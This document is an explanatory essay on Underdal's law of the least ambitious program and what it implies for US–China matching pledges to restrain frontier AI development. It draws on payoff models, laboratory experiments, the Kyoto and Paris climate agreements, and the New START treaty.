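# The law of the least ambitious program and US–China matching pledges on frontier AI

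## What the law says and where it came from

The law of the least ambitious program is the claim that when every important party to an international agreement must consent, joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal derived it in 1980 from the problem of managing shared fish stocks, and scholars of environmental treaties later took it up. It also bears on a promise by one rival to hold back as far as the other does and no further. If both rivals make that promise, does the more reluctant one decide for both?

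The rivals here are the United States and China, and the pledges concern frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their time. Frontier AI restraint means limits on training these systems, on the research behind them or on their release, up to slowing or pausing their development. A matching pledge is a promise to accept such limits only as far as a named rival does. Underdal starts from what the parties want and works out what they can agree on, so his reasoning cannot settle the factual question of which government wants less restraint.

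### Underdal's claim

Underdal (1980), in *The politics of international fisheries management*, studied the North-East Atlantic, where fleets from several countries fished the same stocks. Each country gained by catching more, but all of them lost if the stocks collapsed, and no higher authority could force a catch limit on a government that refused it. Dozens of things might shape negotiations in that position. According to his former collaborator David Victor, in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (2016), Underdal concentrated on two of them, the number of players and the conflicts in their preferences.

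The law rests on three assumptions. The political scientists Hovi and Sprinz set them out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) before turning to their criticisms of the law, which make up most of the article.

Underdal assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state it would bind, because most international decisions are agreements that states negotiate. As a generalisation about diplomatic practice, this holds up fairly well for environmental treaties. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the decision rules in treaties, but 79% of the rules that governments use in practice. So governments that could take a vote often seem to prefer not to. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf suggests why in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). He argues that when a small group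 of governments negotiates uniform rules for all its members, a cautious government has good reason to insist on unanimity even if a majority vote would suit it on the matter at hand, since it may be in the minority next time.

He also assumed that states are purposive, meaning that a government chooses its position based on the consequences it expects. Those expectations may be wrong, and if they change, the position can change too. A government that opposes a catch limit because it thinks the fish stock is healthy may support the same limit after a survey shows otherwise.

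The remaining assumption is that each state cares only about its own payoff and neither welcomes nor resents what other states gain. This is the hardest of the three to apply to military rivals. If Washington and Beijing each count the other's gain as their own loss, a limit that helps both equally may be worth little to either, and there is less room for agreement than Underdal's reasoning implies. Hovi and Sprinz point out that he described the assumptions as simplifications useful to the theory, not as descriptions of real states.

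A government compares each proposed measure with what it would have if the talks failed, and it signs only if the measure leaves it better off. A measure can therefore pass only if every government prefers it to failure. If the measures are ranked from weakest to strictest, each government has a point beyond which it would rather have no agreement, and the lowest of those points limits the whole group. In Underdal's wording, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party." That party is the laggard, and the laggard's limit is the most restraint it will accept.

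The law sets a ceiling on what the parties can agree to, though some writers read it as a forecast that the laggard's favourite option wins. Talks may end anywhere below that ceiling, or collapse. The ceiling can also be well above the laggard's favourite option, because a laggard may accept a good deal more than it would choose on its own.

Underdal attached two conditions to the law. The matter must be one that states can manage only through agreement "among all significant parties", and they must be considering the regulation "only on its own merits".

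The condition about merits means that governments judge a catch limit on its own. Once somebody adds money, a trade concession or a threat, the laggard is judging a package, and it may accept a stricter limit than it otherwise would. Underdal allowed that arguments, side payments (benefits given to a reluctant party for its consent) and political pressure can all shift a reluctant state. Side payments and threats take the negotiation outside the law's conditions, but the law still applies when a good argument convinces the laggard that the measure is worth more and it accepts a stricter limit.

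Buying consent can also be expensive. Scharpf studied West Germany, where the federal government needed the agreement of the regional states (Länder) for most important legislation. To get the national policies it wanted, it often had to improve the Länder's finances. Its share of total revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983, with no matching fall in its responsibilities. Underdal thought the exceptions did not change the general tendency toward unambitious agreements, because in most cases the states that want joint action bear the burden of proof and most of those that oppose it have a veto.

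### Who holds a veto

The phrase "all significant parties" is vague but important. If any state could stop an agreement by staying out, the least interested government in the world would set the level of every treaty. Hovi and Sprinz report that Underdal added in a 1998 chapter that only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. Any state can refuse to join a program, but it can stop the others from adopting it only if the agreement cannot do without it.

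Hovi and Sprinz use the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries. The United States repudiated it, but the other parties went ahead, and the protocol entered into force in 2005 (Bodansky 2012, *A Tale of Two Architectures*). Hovi and Sprinz conclude that even a superpower may not always be pivotal, and that what counts as pivotal depends on the context.

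Kyoto supports the narrower conclusion that American refusal did not stop the treaty from becoming law among the rest. Victor thinks the treaty could not do its job for long with so many large emitters outside its targets. Narrowing the group to supposedly more ambitious countries was bound to fail in the end, he argues, because most of the growth in emissions came from the countries left out. It makes sense to call a party pivotal if the agreement would fail or be pointless without it. On the Kyoto evidence, the United States was not pivotal to entry into force, but it may well have been pivotal to the treaty's purpose of protecting the climate. Underdal went on using the idea in work on climate policy. In *Distributive Fairness*, Underdal and Wei (2015) calculate what 15 ways of sharing the burden would cost seven "potentially pivotal actors".

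In a matching pledge between two states, both are pivotal, because each has made its restraint conditional on the other's and so either can end the restraint of both. It is harder to judge which countries outside the pair are pivotal. A third country that could build comparable systems while the two held back would have no part in the negotiations and no formal veto, but it could still make the pledges pointless.

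### Two meanings of "ambitious"

Underdal's claim ranks programs by ambition, and neither of his formulations fixes exactly what ambition is. Hovi and Sprinz separate two meanings.

Ambition can mean how far a proposal departs, in any direction, from what states are doing now. It can also mean the amount of cooperation. Other things being equal, a proposal is then more ambitious if it has more parties, covers more issues, sets stricter rules or gives more authority to a common body.

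Suppose a group of states already limits its joint fish catch to 100,000 tonnes. One government proposes a limit of 80,000 and another proposes 120,000. The two proposals are equally ambitious if ambition means distance from the status quo. If it means the amount of cooperation, 80,000 is the most ambitious option, the present limit comes next, and 120,000 is the least ambitious because it undoes part of what the group has agreed.

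Hovi and Sprinz measure ambition by the amount of cooperation, which is also the right measure for frontier AI because people want to know how much restraint a US–China agreement would contain. Measuring ambition by distance from the status quo usually gives the same ranking where no joint limit exists yet, because any joint limit both departs from the status quo and adds cooperation. The two measures differ once there is a limit to repeal, since repealing it would depart from the status quo but reduce cooperation.

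Hovi and Sprinz acknowledge a weakness in this measure but set it aside. Real proposals differ in several ways at once, and if one covers more issues while another has stricter rules, it may be impossible to say which involves more cooperation. For example, one draft might halt only the very largest training runs while another puts light conditions on training, research and release. Neither is clearly more ambitious. The law needs proposals that can be ranked from least to most ambitious, so it works best when applied to one issue at a time. A government may be the less ambitious party on training limits and the more ambitious one on release.

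### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

Political scientists have two other well-known theories about decisions that need everyone's consent, and Hovi and Sprinz complain that some authors treat all three as the same. The theories overlap but lead to different predictions.

George Tsebelis built the theory of veto players to compare national political systems. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Changing a law in Greece takes a vote of parliament. In the United States, it takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. Hovi and Sprinz remark that Underdal's 1998 refinement comes close to borrowing Tsebelis's definition.

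Tsebelis argues that how easily a policy can change depends on how many veto players there are and how far apart they stand. Adding a veto player makes change harder or has no effect, and moving the players further apart makes it harder. In Underdal's law, these changes matter only if they alter the laggard's limit.

A small example shows how Underdal's and Tsebelis's theories differ. Suppose restraint runs from 0, meaning no joint limit, to 10. State A would most like 2 and state B would most like 9, and each prefers whichever option is nearer to its favourite, as Tsebelis assumes. If the status quo is 0, A gains from any level between 0 and 4, and B would like to go much higher. Underdal's ceiling is therefore 4. Tsebelis adds that the outcome below that ceiling depends on who makes the offer. If A can make B a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the result is 2. If B makes the proposal, it asks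 for just under 4 and A accepts. In this example, the keener state can nearly double the restraint by making the proposal, without money or threats and without exceeding A's limit.

If a third state joins and its favourite is 5, nothing changes, because it also welcomes every move that A and B both welcome. Tsebelis calls this absorption, meaning that a player whose favourite lies between the others' adds no obstacle. If the third state's favourite is 1, the ceiling drops to 2.

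The theories are compatible up to this point, but they differ when a joint rule is already in force. If the status quo is 5 and A and B still favour 2 and 9, A wants less restraint and B wants more, so each blocks the other and the rule stays at 5. A is still the least enthusiastic party, but it does not get its way. In Tsebelis's theory the existing rule has the advantage, whether strict or lax, while in Underdal's the party that wants the least restraint does.

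Scharpf's joint-decision trap also favours the status quo, but he explains how governments get stuck there and what they lose by it. He was trying to explain the European Community of the 1980s, which he described as frustrated without falling apart and resilient without making progress. He had seen something similar in West Germany. In both places, central decisions depended directly on the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of the member governments.

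The argument depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree. When governments first set up a joint system, the default is that each goes on deciding for itself, so a government with nothing to gain stays out unless the others pay it to join. Underdal had this situation in mind. Once the system is running and leaving would do a member serious harm, the default is that the existing common policy continues. A single member that still likes the policy can then keep it in place, even as circumstances change and the policy fits them less and less well.

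The Community's farm policy was Scharpf's main example. It kept food prices far above world levels, farmers overproduced, and the cost of the price guarantees rose from a little over 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Britain and West Germany paid in more than they got out. If the least enthusiastic party sets the limit, a reluctant Britain should have been able to hold spending down. But even the improvised adjustments of 1984 came only after the combined threats of British exit and the policy's bankruptcy. This fits Scharpf's account, because a believable threat to leave changes the consequences of failing to agree. West Germany is a less clear example, because it had itself insisted on high prices to protect its farmers, so it went along partly because it was getting what it had asked for.

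Scharpf drew two further conclusions that neither Underdal nor Tsebelis reaches. Members of such a system can lose the ability to act alone, even on problems where the group has agreed on nothing, so pressing problems go unaddressed by both the group and its members. The system also blocks its own reform, because governments will compromise on policy more readily than they will give up their vetoes. He argued that unanimity does much less damage when governments stop bargaining from self-interest and treat the issue as a shared problem, though he thought this cooperative attitude hard to create and easy to lose. In *The Joint‐Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), he called his original analysis basically valid, if simplified, and said it needed a companion account of the decisions that European courts and central bankers take without the governments.

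In the example with A and B, the only difference is what happens if talks fail. If the existing rule of 5 stays in place, A is stuck with more restraint than it wants. If both states go back to acting alone, A can hold out, and the ceiling is 4 again. One of Hovi and Sprinz's main objections is that Underdal took acting alone for granted as the alternative to agreement. That assumption is reasonable for two states negotiating their first joint limit. Scharpf's case would apply to them only after they adopted a rule that neither could easily leave.

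## How a matching pledge sets the level of restraint

Two states negotiating their first joint limit must also choose its form. They can agree on a uniform commitment, a single number that binds both and takes effect only if both consent. They can exchange matching pledges, which don't specify a number. Or they can use pledge-and-review, the system used in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, in which each state announces its own commitment and the others periodically examine it.

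The laggard's reluctance matters more under some of these forms than others. A uniform commitment can be no stricter than the laggard's limit. Under matching pledges, the lower offer sets the level of restraint for both states. Under pledge-and-review, no state's restraint formally depends on another's, so each does what it would have done anyway, plus whatever the review adds. A small model shows how far the laggard's own offer can fall short of its limit.

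### Two states with similar stakes

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the amounts of restraint that two states undertake, in any unit that allows comparison. The payoff of state *i* is

payoff of *i* = *b*ᵢ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) − *r*ᵢ²/2

The number *b*ᵢ is the state's stake, or what it gains from each unit of restraint, whether its own or its rival's. The last term is what the state loses through its own restraint, and each further unit adds a larger loss than the one before. A state benefits from its rival's restraint without giving anything up, which makes free-riding attractive. The model fits the fisheries and climate cases from which the law comes, but whether restraint on frontier AI works this way is a separate question.

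A state acting alone adds restraint until the cost of another unit equals its benefit, which happens when its restraint *r* equals its stake *b*. Suppose the keener state's stake is 3 and the laggard's is 2.5. If each acts alone, their levels of restraint are 3 and 2.5, and their payoffs are 12 and about 10.6.

Under a uniform commitment, each unit of restraint a state accepts brings a second unit from its rival. This doubles each state's preferred level to 2*b*, which is 6 for the keener state and 5 for the laggard. Both are well above what either would do alone. The laggard's payoff peaks at 12.5 when the common level is 5, then declines slowly, reaching 10.6, its payoff from refusing, at about 6.9. That is the highest level it would accept. If the keener state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 6, the laggard does better by signing (12) than by refusing (10.6).

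Now suppose the keener state promises to match whatever the laggard does. The laggard then chooses the level for both, and it chooses 5. The keener state has no way to move them from 5 to 6, because the laggard already has its best outcome.

If both states promise only to match each other, the promises do not fix a level, because the states would keep them by both doing 4 or by both doing nothing. Somebody has to name a number. If each names a maximum and promises to match the other up to it, the lower maximum applies. Neither state can do better than to name its own favourite level, so the result is 5 again. A matching pledge therefore tends to end up at the laggard's favourite level, while a negotiated uniform commitment can go as high as the laggard's limit.

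Even so, 5 each is a big improvement on 3 and 2.5, raising total restraint from 5.5 to 10. The level that would maximise the combined payoff is only slightly higher, at 5.5 each. Because their stakes are so close, the two countries lose little when the laggard sets the level.

However, each state can gain by breaking the pledge for as long as the other keeps it. With both at 5, the laggard could raise its payoff from 12.5 to 15.6 by dropping to 2.5, and the keener state could raise its payoff from 17.5 to 19.5 by dropping to 3. Matching works only if each state can see what the other is doing and respond quickly enough that cheating brings no net gain.

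### When the laggard cares much less

The result changes if the stakes are 3 and 1. Without a deal, the states restrain themselves by 3 and 1, with payoffs of 7.5 and 3.5. The laggard's preferred uniform level is 2, which would give it a payoff of only 2, so it refuses every uniform deal, even at that level. It is willing to restrain itself a little on its own, but it already benefits from its rival's three units of restraint, and a deal would require it to match its rival. In this model the laggard rejects all uniform commitments whenever its stake is less than two-thirds of the other state's.

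The keener state can try to change what happens if the talks fail by announcing that it will adopt no restraint unless the laggard signs. If the laggard believes this, its fallback becomes its own single unit of restraint, with a payoff of 0.5, and it will accept any common level up to about 3.7. The keener state prefers any common level above about 1.4 to its original payoff of 7.5. Both states would therefore accept a common level between about 1.4 and 3.7, whereas before the announcement no common level was acceptable to both.

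In a one-off negotiation, the laggard should ignore the keener state's threat to abandon restraint. Carrying out the threat would leave the keener state with a payoff of 3, and it could get back to 7.5 by resuming the restraint it originally wanted. Abandoning restraint lowers a state's payoff by half the square of its stake, which is 4.5 for the keener state and 0.5 for the laggard. So the state with the most reason to make the threat would lose nine times as much by carrying it out as the laggard would.

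Repetition gives the keener state more reason to hold out. A deal at 2 each would give it 10 instead of 7.5 in every period, which would make up for the loss from one period of holding out within two periods. A deal at 3.7 each would make up for that loss in one period. A laggard that thinks its rival is patient may give in early.

A legislature might also make the threat believable by ruling out unmatched restraint in advance. During the Kyoto negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against a treaty that would let developing countries make their commitments later. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2015), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, read the vote as a demand for a reciprocal deal that Americans could trust. The United States never took on a Kyoto target. But a country that plans little restraint gives up little by withholding it, so the vote is weak evidence that a state keen on restraint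 could also refuse to act alone.

A promise to match is milder than a threat to do nothing. If the keener state matches whatever the laggard does, the laggard raises its restraint from 1 to 2, and the keener state lowers its own from 3 to 2. Total restraint is still 4, so anyone who cares only about the total gains nothing. The keener state is better off because the laggard now carries half the burden, and its payoff rises from 7.5 to 10. To keep its pledge, however, the keener state must not return to 3, even though it would do slightly better there if the laggard stayed at 2.

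With a stake of 0.5, the laggard would pick a level of 1. Total restraint would fall from 3.5 without the pledge to 2 with it, and even the keener state would be worse off, with a payoff of 5.5 instead of 6.

| Stakes | Each state alone | Highest uniform level the laggard will sign | Keener state matches the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2.5 | 3 and 2.5 (total 5.5) | 6.9 each | 5 each (total 10) |
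| 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 (total 4) | none | 2 each (total 4) |
| 3 and 0.5 | 3 and 0.5 (total 3.5) | none | 1 each (total 2) |

In every row, matching doubles the restraint the laggard would choose alone. It lowers the keener state's restraint if the laggard's stake is less than half the keener state's, and it lowers total restraint if the laggard's stake is less than a third. These fractions depend on the payoff formula and would change with different cost curves. The general pattern is less sensitive to the formula. The wider the gap between the two states' stakes, the more restraint the keener state gives up under a matching pledge.

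### Making the lowest bid binding on everyone

Some economists think matching pledges are worthwhile even though the lowest offer pulls the others down. In a comment in *Nature* shortly before the 2015 Paris climate conference, Cramton and colleagues argued that negotiators should replace individual promises with a common commitment, on the principle of "I will if you will". They wanted every country to charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions.

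A game illustrates the principle. Ten players have $10 each, and each pledges some of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 20 cents of each dollar they put in. If the pledges are independent, a selfish player gives nothing, whatever the others do. Suppose the referee instead makes everyone contribute the amount of the lowest pledge. A player who pledges nothing still ends with $10, while one who pledges $10 ends with between $10 and $20, depending on the others' pledges. Nobody can lose by pledging everything, so all ten do, and each ends with $20.

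The lowest-bid rule works by protecting players who bid high. A player is held to a high bid only if all the others have bid at least as much, so no player risks restraining itself while others free-ride. Cramton and colleagues compare this with speed limits. If drivers each chose their own limit, enforcing it would be pointless, because everyone would already be driving at the speed they wanted. A common limit can be lower than nearly every driver's own choice, because it slows down the other drivers too.

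Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, argues that bargaining over a uniform carbon price creates a "countervailing force" against self-interest. A country bargaining over its own emissions quota wants the quota to be as large as possible. When the bargaining is over a carbon price that applies to all, a higher price raises the country's own costs but also makes every other country cut emissions. The same effect raises the favourite level from *b* to 2*b* in the two-state model.

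The force gets stronger with more states. If *n* states share the benefits in the same way, each state's favourite uniform level is *n* times its own stake, and the best level for the group is *n* times the average stake. The lowest-bid rule produces *n* times the smallest stake. It removes free-riding, but states still disagree about the right level, and the rule gives the state with the smallest stake its favourite. The ten-player game does not show this because its players are identical and all want the maximum.

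Weitzman assumes a majority vote weighted by population, not a rule that adopts the lowest bid. The vote would pick roughly the median country's preferred price, and he shows that the result is close to efficient if that country's benefit per person is close to the average. In his chapter of the book edited by Cramton and colleagues, he says that the near-unanimity of the UN climate talks makes significant progress "virtually impossible". The *Nature* comment by Cramton and colleagues also proposes setting the carbon price by a super-majority vote, which would leave a "coalition of the willing". So these advocates of "I will if you will" would not let the least willing country set the price.

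His argument also relies on one price being easier to agree on than a separate quota for each country, which he calls a plausible conjecture that he cannot prove. The point applies to any matching pledge, because the parties need a common unit in which to match. For example, countries that wanted to cut emissions by equal percentages would first argue about the baseline year.

Cramton and colleagues also give an example of how one holdout can undo cooperation in a mostly willing group. Nine of ten equal countries are willing to cooperate but do not want to be exploited. One of the nine tolerates no defectors, the next tolerates one, and so on up to eight. The tenth country is poor and will not cooperate whatever the others do. Its defection leads the country with no tolerance to defect, which makes two defectors, so the country that tolerates only one defects too, and this continues until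 nobody cooperates. They concede that a common commitment does not solve this by itself, and they would add a payment to the poor country.

### The lowest-bid rule in the laboratory

Economists have tested the rule on people playing for money. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*. They recruited 500 participants in Munich and put them in groups of four, without mentioning climate change. The players in each group started with 200, 120, 100 and 80 units and could invest part of this money in a joint project. For every unit that anyone invested, each player got back between 0.4 and 0.8 units, depending on the player. Since no return reached 1, a selfish player would invest nothing.

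Before investing, the players decided whether to take part in a negotiation, and those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three sets of rules. Under individual commitments, each player's commitment bound only that player. Under tailored commitments, the group had to agree unanimously on how much each player would invest. Under the uniform commitment, each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who had joined. Everyone played five rounds, with new groups each time.

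When the experimenters enforced the commitments, players under the lowest-bid rule invested 83% of the amount that would have been best for the group, compared with 45% under individual commitments and 48% under tailored ones. Between 82% and 88% of players joined the negotiation in each case. The tailored rule did badly because only 43% of its negotiations ended in an agreement. Those agreements committed players to 87% of the best level, compared with 89% under the lowest-bid rule.

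Without enforcement, standard theory predicts no investment under any of the rules, because players can break their promises without penalty. People still invested 52% of the best level under the lowest-bid rule and 34% under each of the other two. Enforcement added 31 percentage points under the lowest-bid rule, but only 11 under individual commitments and 14 under tailored ones. That fits the speed-limit argument, since there is more to enforce when the common limit is demanding.

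These results are good evidence that a matching rule can overcome free-riding. They are much weaker evidence about laggards, because no player's payoffs made them a serious one. Even the players with the lowest return, 0.4, got back 1.6 units for every unit they invested if all four invested equally, so they gained from raising the common level. Two of the four players stopped gaining when the group's total reached 300 units, and the other two at 340. The best total for the group was 300, so a sensible player with the lowest target would have proposed it. Schmidt and Ockenfels did not test a gap like the one in the two-state model with stakes of 3 and 1, where the laggard's bid is 2 and the best level for the pair is 4.

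A player with a return of 0.4 would have proposed zero if only two players had joined, because it would have got back only 0.8 for each unit it put in. The rule worked for these players because two or three others were matching them, but in a pledge between two states, each has only one other state matching it.

In a version with four identical players, the lowest-bid rule lost its advantage over tailored commitments. Players invested 57% under the lowest-bid rule, 58% under tailored commitments and 41% under individual commitments. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the lowest-bid rule won in the main experiment largely because its uniform commitment gave unequal players something simple to agree on. Two states that can negotiate patiently over each other's circumstances may need that simplicity less.

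They also write that some countries will always oppose an ambitious climate policy, and that bringing them in under a lowest-common-denominator rule "would impede any cooperation". They suggest starting with a few large emitters and bringing in the rest later.

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports an experiment in which players could form a coalition whose members had to contribute a minimum amount. When each member suggested a minimum and the smallest suggestion bound them all, participation and members' contributions rose substantially. But some players still stayed out, and the resulting inequality between insiders and outsiders made members less willing to contribute. When the experimenters made everyone take part in the negotiation, groups often came close to the best possible result.

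Dannenberg and colleagues found that coalitions that asked less of each member did not attract more members, contrary to theory and to a common argument for modest agreements. If the same holds for governments, keeping a pledge weak may not bring in reluctant states.

### Pledge-and-review

Pledge-and-review avoids the laggard's veto because it sets no common level. According to Cramton and colleagues, Japan proposed it for the UN climate talks in 1991. In the model, it leaves each state at *r* = *b*, the restraint it would have chosen alone. With stakes of 3 and 1, this produces as much total restraint as matching, and with stakes of 3 and 0.5 it produces more. When the stakes are similar, it produces much less, 5.5 against 10 under matching.

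Cramton and colleagues think this happened in climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009, they say, China pledged to emit what it had expected to emit anyway, and India pledged even less. They quote the UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, who told an interviewer before the Paris conference that countries were acting because "it's good for their economies". They expected the hoped-for "upward spiral of ambition" to turn downward, because countries that did more than their share would see others doing less and become discouraged.

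Others see the modesty as a strength. Brunnée (2020), in *International Environmental Law and Climate Change*, argues that the rules on state consent, entry into force and amendment had hindered a lasting system of climate commitments for all states. The Paris Agreement avoids some of these constraints by letting each government choose its own policies. Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, judged it a firmer foundation than the more ambitious Kyoto Protocol. In April 2016, 175 countries signed the Paris Agreement on one day.

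In exchange, the level of obligation was low. Many governments opposed any legal duty to achieve their targets, and the conference acknowledged that the first round of pledges was insufficient. Bodansky cites an estimate from the time that carrying them out in full would lead to warming of 2.4 to 2.7°C, while the agreed goal was to stay well below 2°C. Under the agreement, each new pledge is expected to go further than the last. In terms of the model, that expectation and the review might push a state beyond its own *b*.

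The effect of a review is hard to measure in the real world because nobody can observe what countries would have done without it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested it in the laboratory with 195 students in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each. Every chip contributed to the common pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if everyone contributed all their chips. Full cooperation would have left each student with €24, and pure self-interest with €14.50.

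The groups first set a collective target, the median of the members' proposals. Then each student made a non-binding pledge and contributed in two stages. In some sessions the students also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings. Barrett (2015) described such a review as "cheap talk", which in theory should leave behaviour unchanged.

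The grades changed what the students announced more than what they did. Targets and pledges rose when there was a review, but contributions did not rise significantly when the grading came early or in the middle. When it came at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without a review, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and the average risk of losing the €20 fell from 84% to 62%. In every version, the students pledged less than their share of the target and then gave less than they had pledged.

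As a rough guide, a 19% increase in the model with stakes of 3 and 2.5 would raise total restraint from 5.5 to about 6.5, while matching would raise it to 10. Review may influence governments more than grades influenced the students, because parliaments and newspapers follow pledges for years. It may also influence them less, because there are many more than five countries and they state their pledges in units that are hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that the review did harm, and recommended keeping it and adding other measures.

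Students in these groups also followed one another downward without any formal promise to match. Only 11 of the 39 groups contributed 75 chips or more, which gave them at least an even chance of avoiding the loss. Just one of those 11 included a student who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer averaged more than one such student. After seeing how little these students had given, the members who had been willing to cooperate cut their own contributions in the second stage.

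## What happens when the parties cannot agree

In the two-state model, a state that rejected a deal went back to choosing its own level of restraint, and that default gave the laggard its veto. But Hovi and Sprinz point out that established organisations routinely consider proposals to weaken or repeal existing rules. If those talks fail, the existing rule often stays in force.

When a rule is already in place and loosening it requires unanimity, the government that most wants to keep the rule can do so, as in Scharpf's joint-decision trap. Suppose a group needs unanimity both to adopt a catch limit and to loosen it. The government that cares least about the fish can block the limit from being adopted. Once the limit is adopted, the government that cares most can stop the others from loosening it.

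### Three states and an existing rule

Hovi and Sprinz consider the possible cases for three states that must decide unanimously and that keep the existing rule if they cannot agree. As a numerical illustration, restraint can be measured on a scale that starts at 0, where state C favours 2, B favours 5 and A favours 8. Each state prefers whichever option is closer to its favourite.

If the existing rule is 2, C already has what it wants and vetoes anything stricter, as Underdal's law predicts. If the existing rule is 8, A vetoes every proposal to loosen it, and the strictest option survives even though the other two states want less. If the rule is 5, it stays there because A would veto a cut to 2, C would veto a rise to 8, and B would veto either. A rule in the middle is safer because every proposed change has two opponents, whereas a rule at either extreme may depend on one state's veto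 and is vulnerable if that state changes its mind.

As a possible real example, Hovi and Sprinz mention the talks on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first targets after 2012. They saw no way for even the United States to take climate change off the international agenda, because the UN climate convention worked by unanimity.

The outcome is harder to predict when no state wants to keep the existing rule. Suppose the rule is 10, which is stricter than any of the three would like. A prefers 10 to either 5 or 2, so it vetoes both. B and C prefer 8 to 10, so they accept A's proposal, and the most ambitious of the three programs is adopted. Hovi and Sprinz count this against the law, but their result depends on the states choosing among three fixed programs. If B could revise its proposal, it would offer slightly more than 6. A would still prefer that to 10, and B and C would prefer it to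 8. A can be sure only that the rule will not fall below 6. The most enthusiastic state therefore limits how far the others can loosen the rule, which is the reverse of Underdal's law.

If there is no rule yet and the states favour 5, 6 and 7, they all prefer any of the three proposals to having no rule. The result then depends on details such as whether one state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The states may also fail to agree on any proposal and be left with no rule, a danger Underdal wrote about.

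### Rules that are hard to repeal

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed economic sanctions on it. A Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so any of the five could have blocked the sanctions. Lifting them took another Council decision, which any of the five could also block. A permanent member that had reluctantly let the sanctions through could not later withdraw its consent. If the Council had given the sanctions an end date, that member could have waited and vetoed their renewal.

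A large enough majority requirement can have a similar effect without giving any single state a veto. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans trade in the species on its strictest list, Appendix I, and adding or removing a species takes two-thirds of the parties present and voting. If 120 states vote, it takes 80 votes to impose or lift a ban. A ban with 41 to 79 supporters therefore stays in place if it already exists but cannot be adopted if it doesn't. A state that objects to a ban can exempt itself by entering a reservation.

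In both of these cases, governments had adopted the rule themselves, but in the European Union a court changed the rule first. From the late 1980s, the European Court of Justice made it easier for individuals to enforce European law in their national courts, and one of its decisions made governments liable for breaking that law. At the 1996–97 conference on revising the EU treaties, a group of governments led by Britain tried to restrict the Court. Britain proposed limiting liability to grave and manifest breaches and giving governments more room to apply national time limits to claims. It also wanted the treaties to state explicitly that the Court could limit the retrospective effect of its judgments.

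Treaty changes needed unanimity, and the British proposals had nowhere near unanimous support. Hovi and Sprinz attribute their failure to this rule, and point out that the proposals were less ambitious than doing nothing because they would have reduced the Court's powers. The same rule allowed Britain (then a member), France and Germany, which all supported such reforms, to block any treaty change that would have strengthened the Court.

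Britain could not veto the judgments it disliked. The laggard can set the limit only if every change needs a decision it can block. Here the Court changed the default outcome without a vote, and the unanimity rule then protected the new default.

Hovi and Sprinz add that a state may lose much less by leaving an environmental treaty than by leaving the European Union. If a state would lose little by leaving, its real alternative to a rule it dislikes is to act alone, whatever the voting rules are.

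### The order of the votes

The order of voting can also decide which proposal wins. Hovi and Sprinz show this with two states that each prefer either of two proposals to the status quo. The model with stakes of 3 and 2.5 fits their example. The keener state favours a common level of 6, the laggard favours 5, and both prefer either level to acting alone. In this example, the states vote on one proposal at a time, a veto kills a proposal for good, and neither state can make a believable take-it-or-leave-it offer.

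The state whose proposal is voted on last gets its way. If they vote on 6 first, the laggard can safely veto it, because the keener state will then accept 5 rather than have no agreement. If they vote on 5 first, the keener state can veto it, knowing that the laggard will then accept 6.

Hovi and Sprinz count this as another limit on the law, since the more ambitious proposal can win under unanimity. It disproves the law only if the law predicts that the laggard gets its favourite level. The laggard in this example would accept a common level of up to about 6.9, so 6 is below Underdal's ceiling. If the more ambitious state had proposed 8, the laggard would have vetoed it in either order and the result would have been 5.

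The example also depends on a fixed agenda. If the laggard could propose 5 again after the keener state vetoed it, the keener state would lose its advantage. Two governments negotiating directly have no chair to prevent this, so the order of votes matters more inside organisations than in a bilateral deal.

### Agreements with an end date

An expiry date changes the default outcome. The rule continues until that date unless the parties agree to change it, and after that each state acts alone unless they agree to renew it.

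New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it for five more. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers. As the treaty neared expiry in 2020, the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. The treaty survived because President Biden agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks after taking office.

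New START lapsed when its extension ran out on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing its numerical limits for another year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Because the treaty had an end date, the United States could let the limits end by not answering, without withdrawing from the treaty or voting against it.

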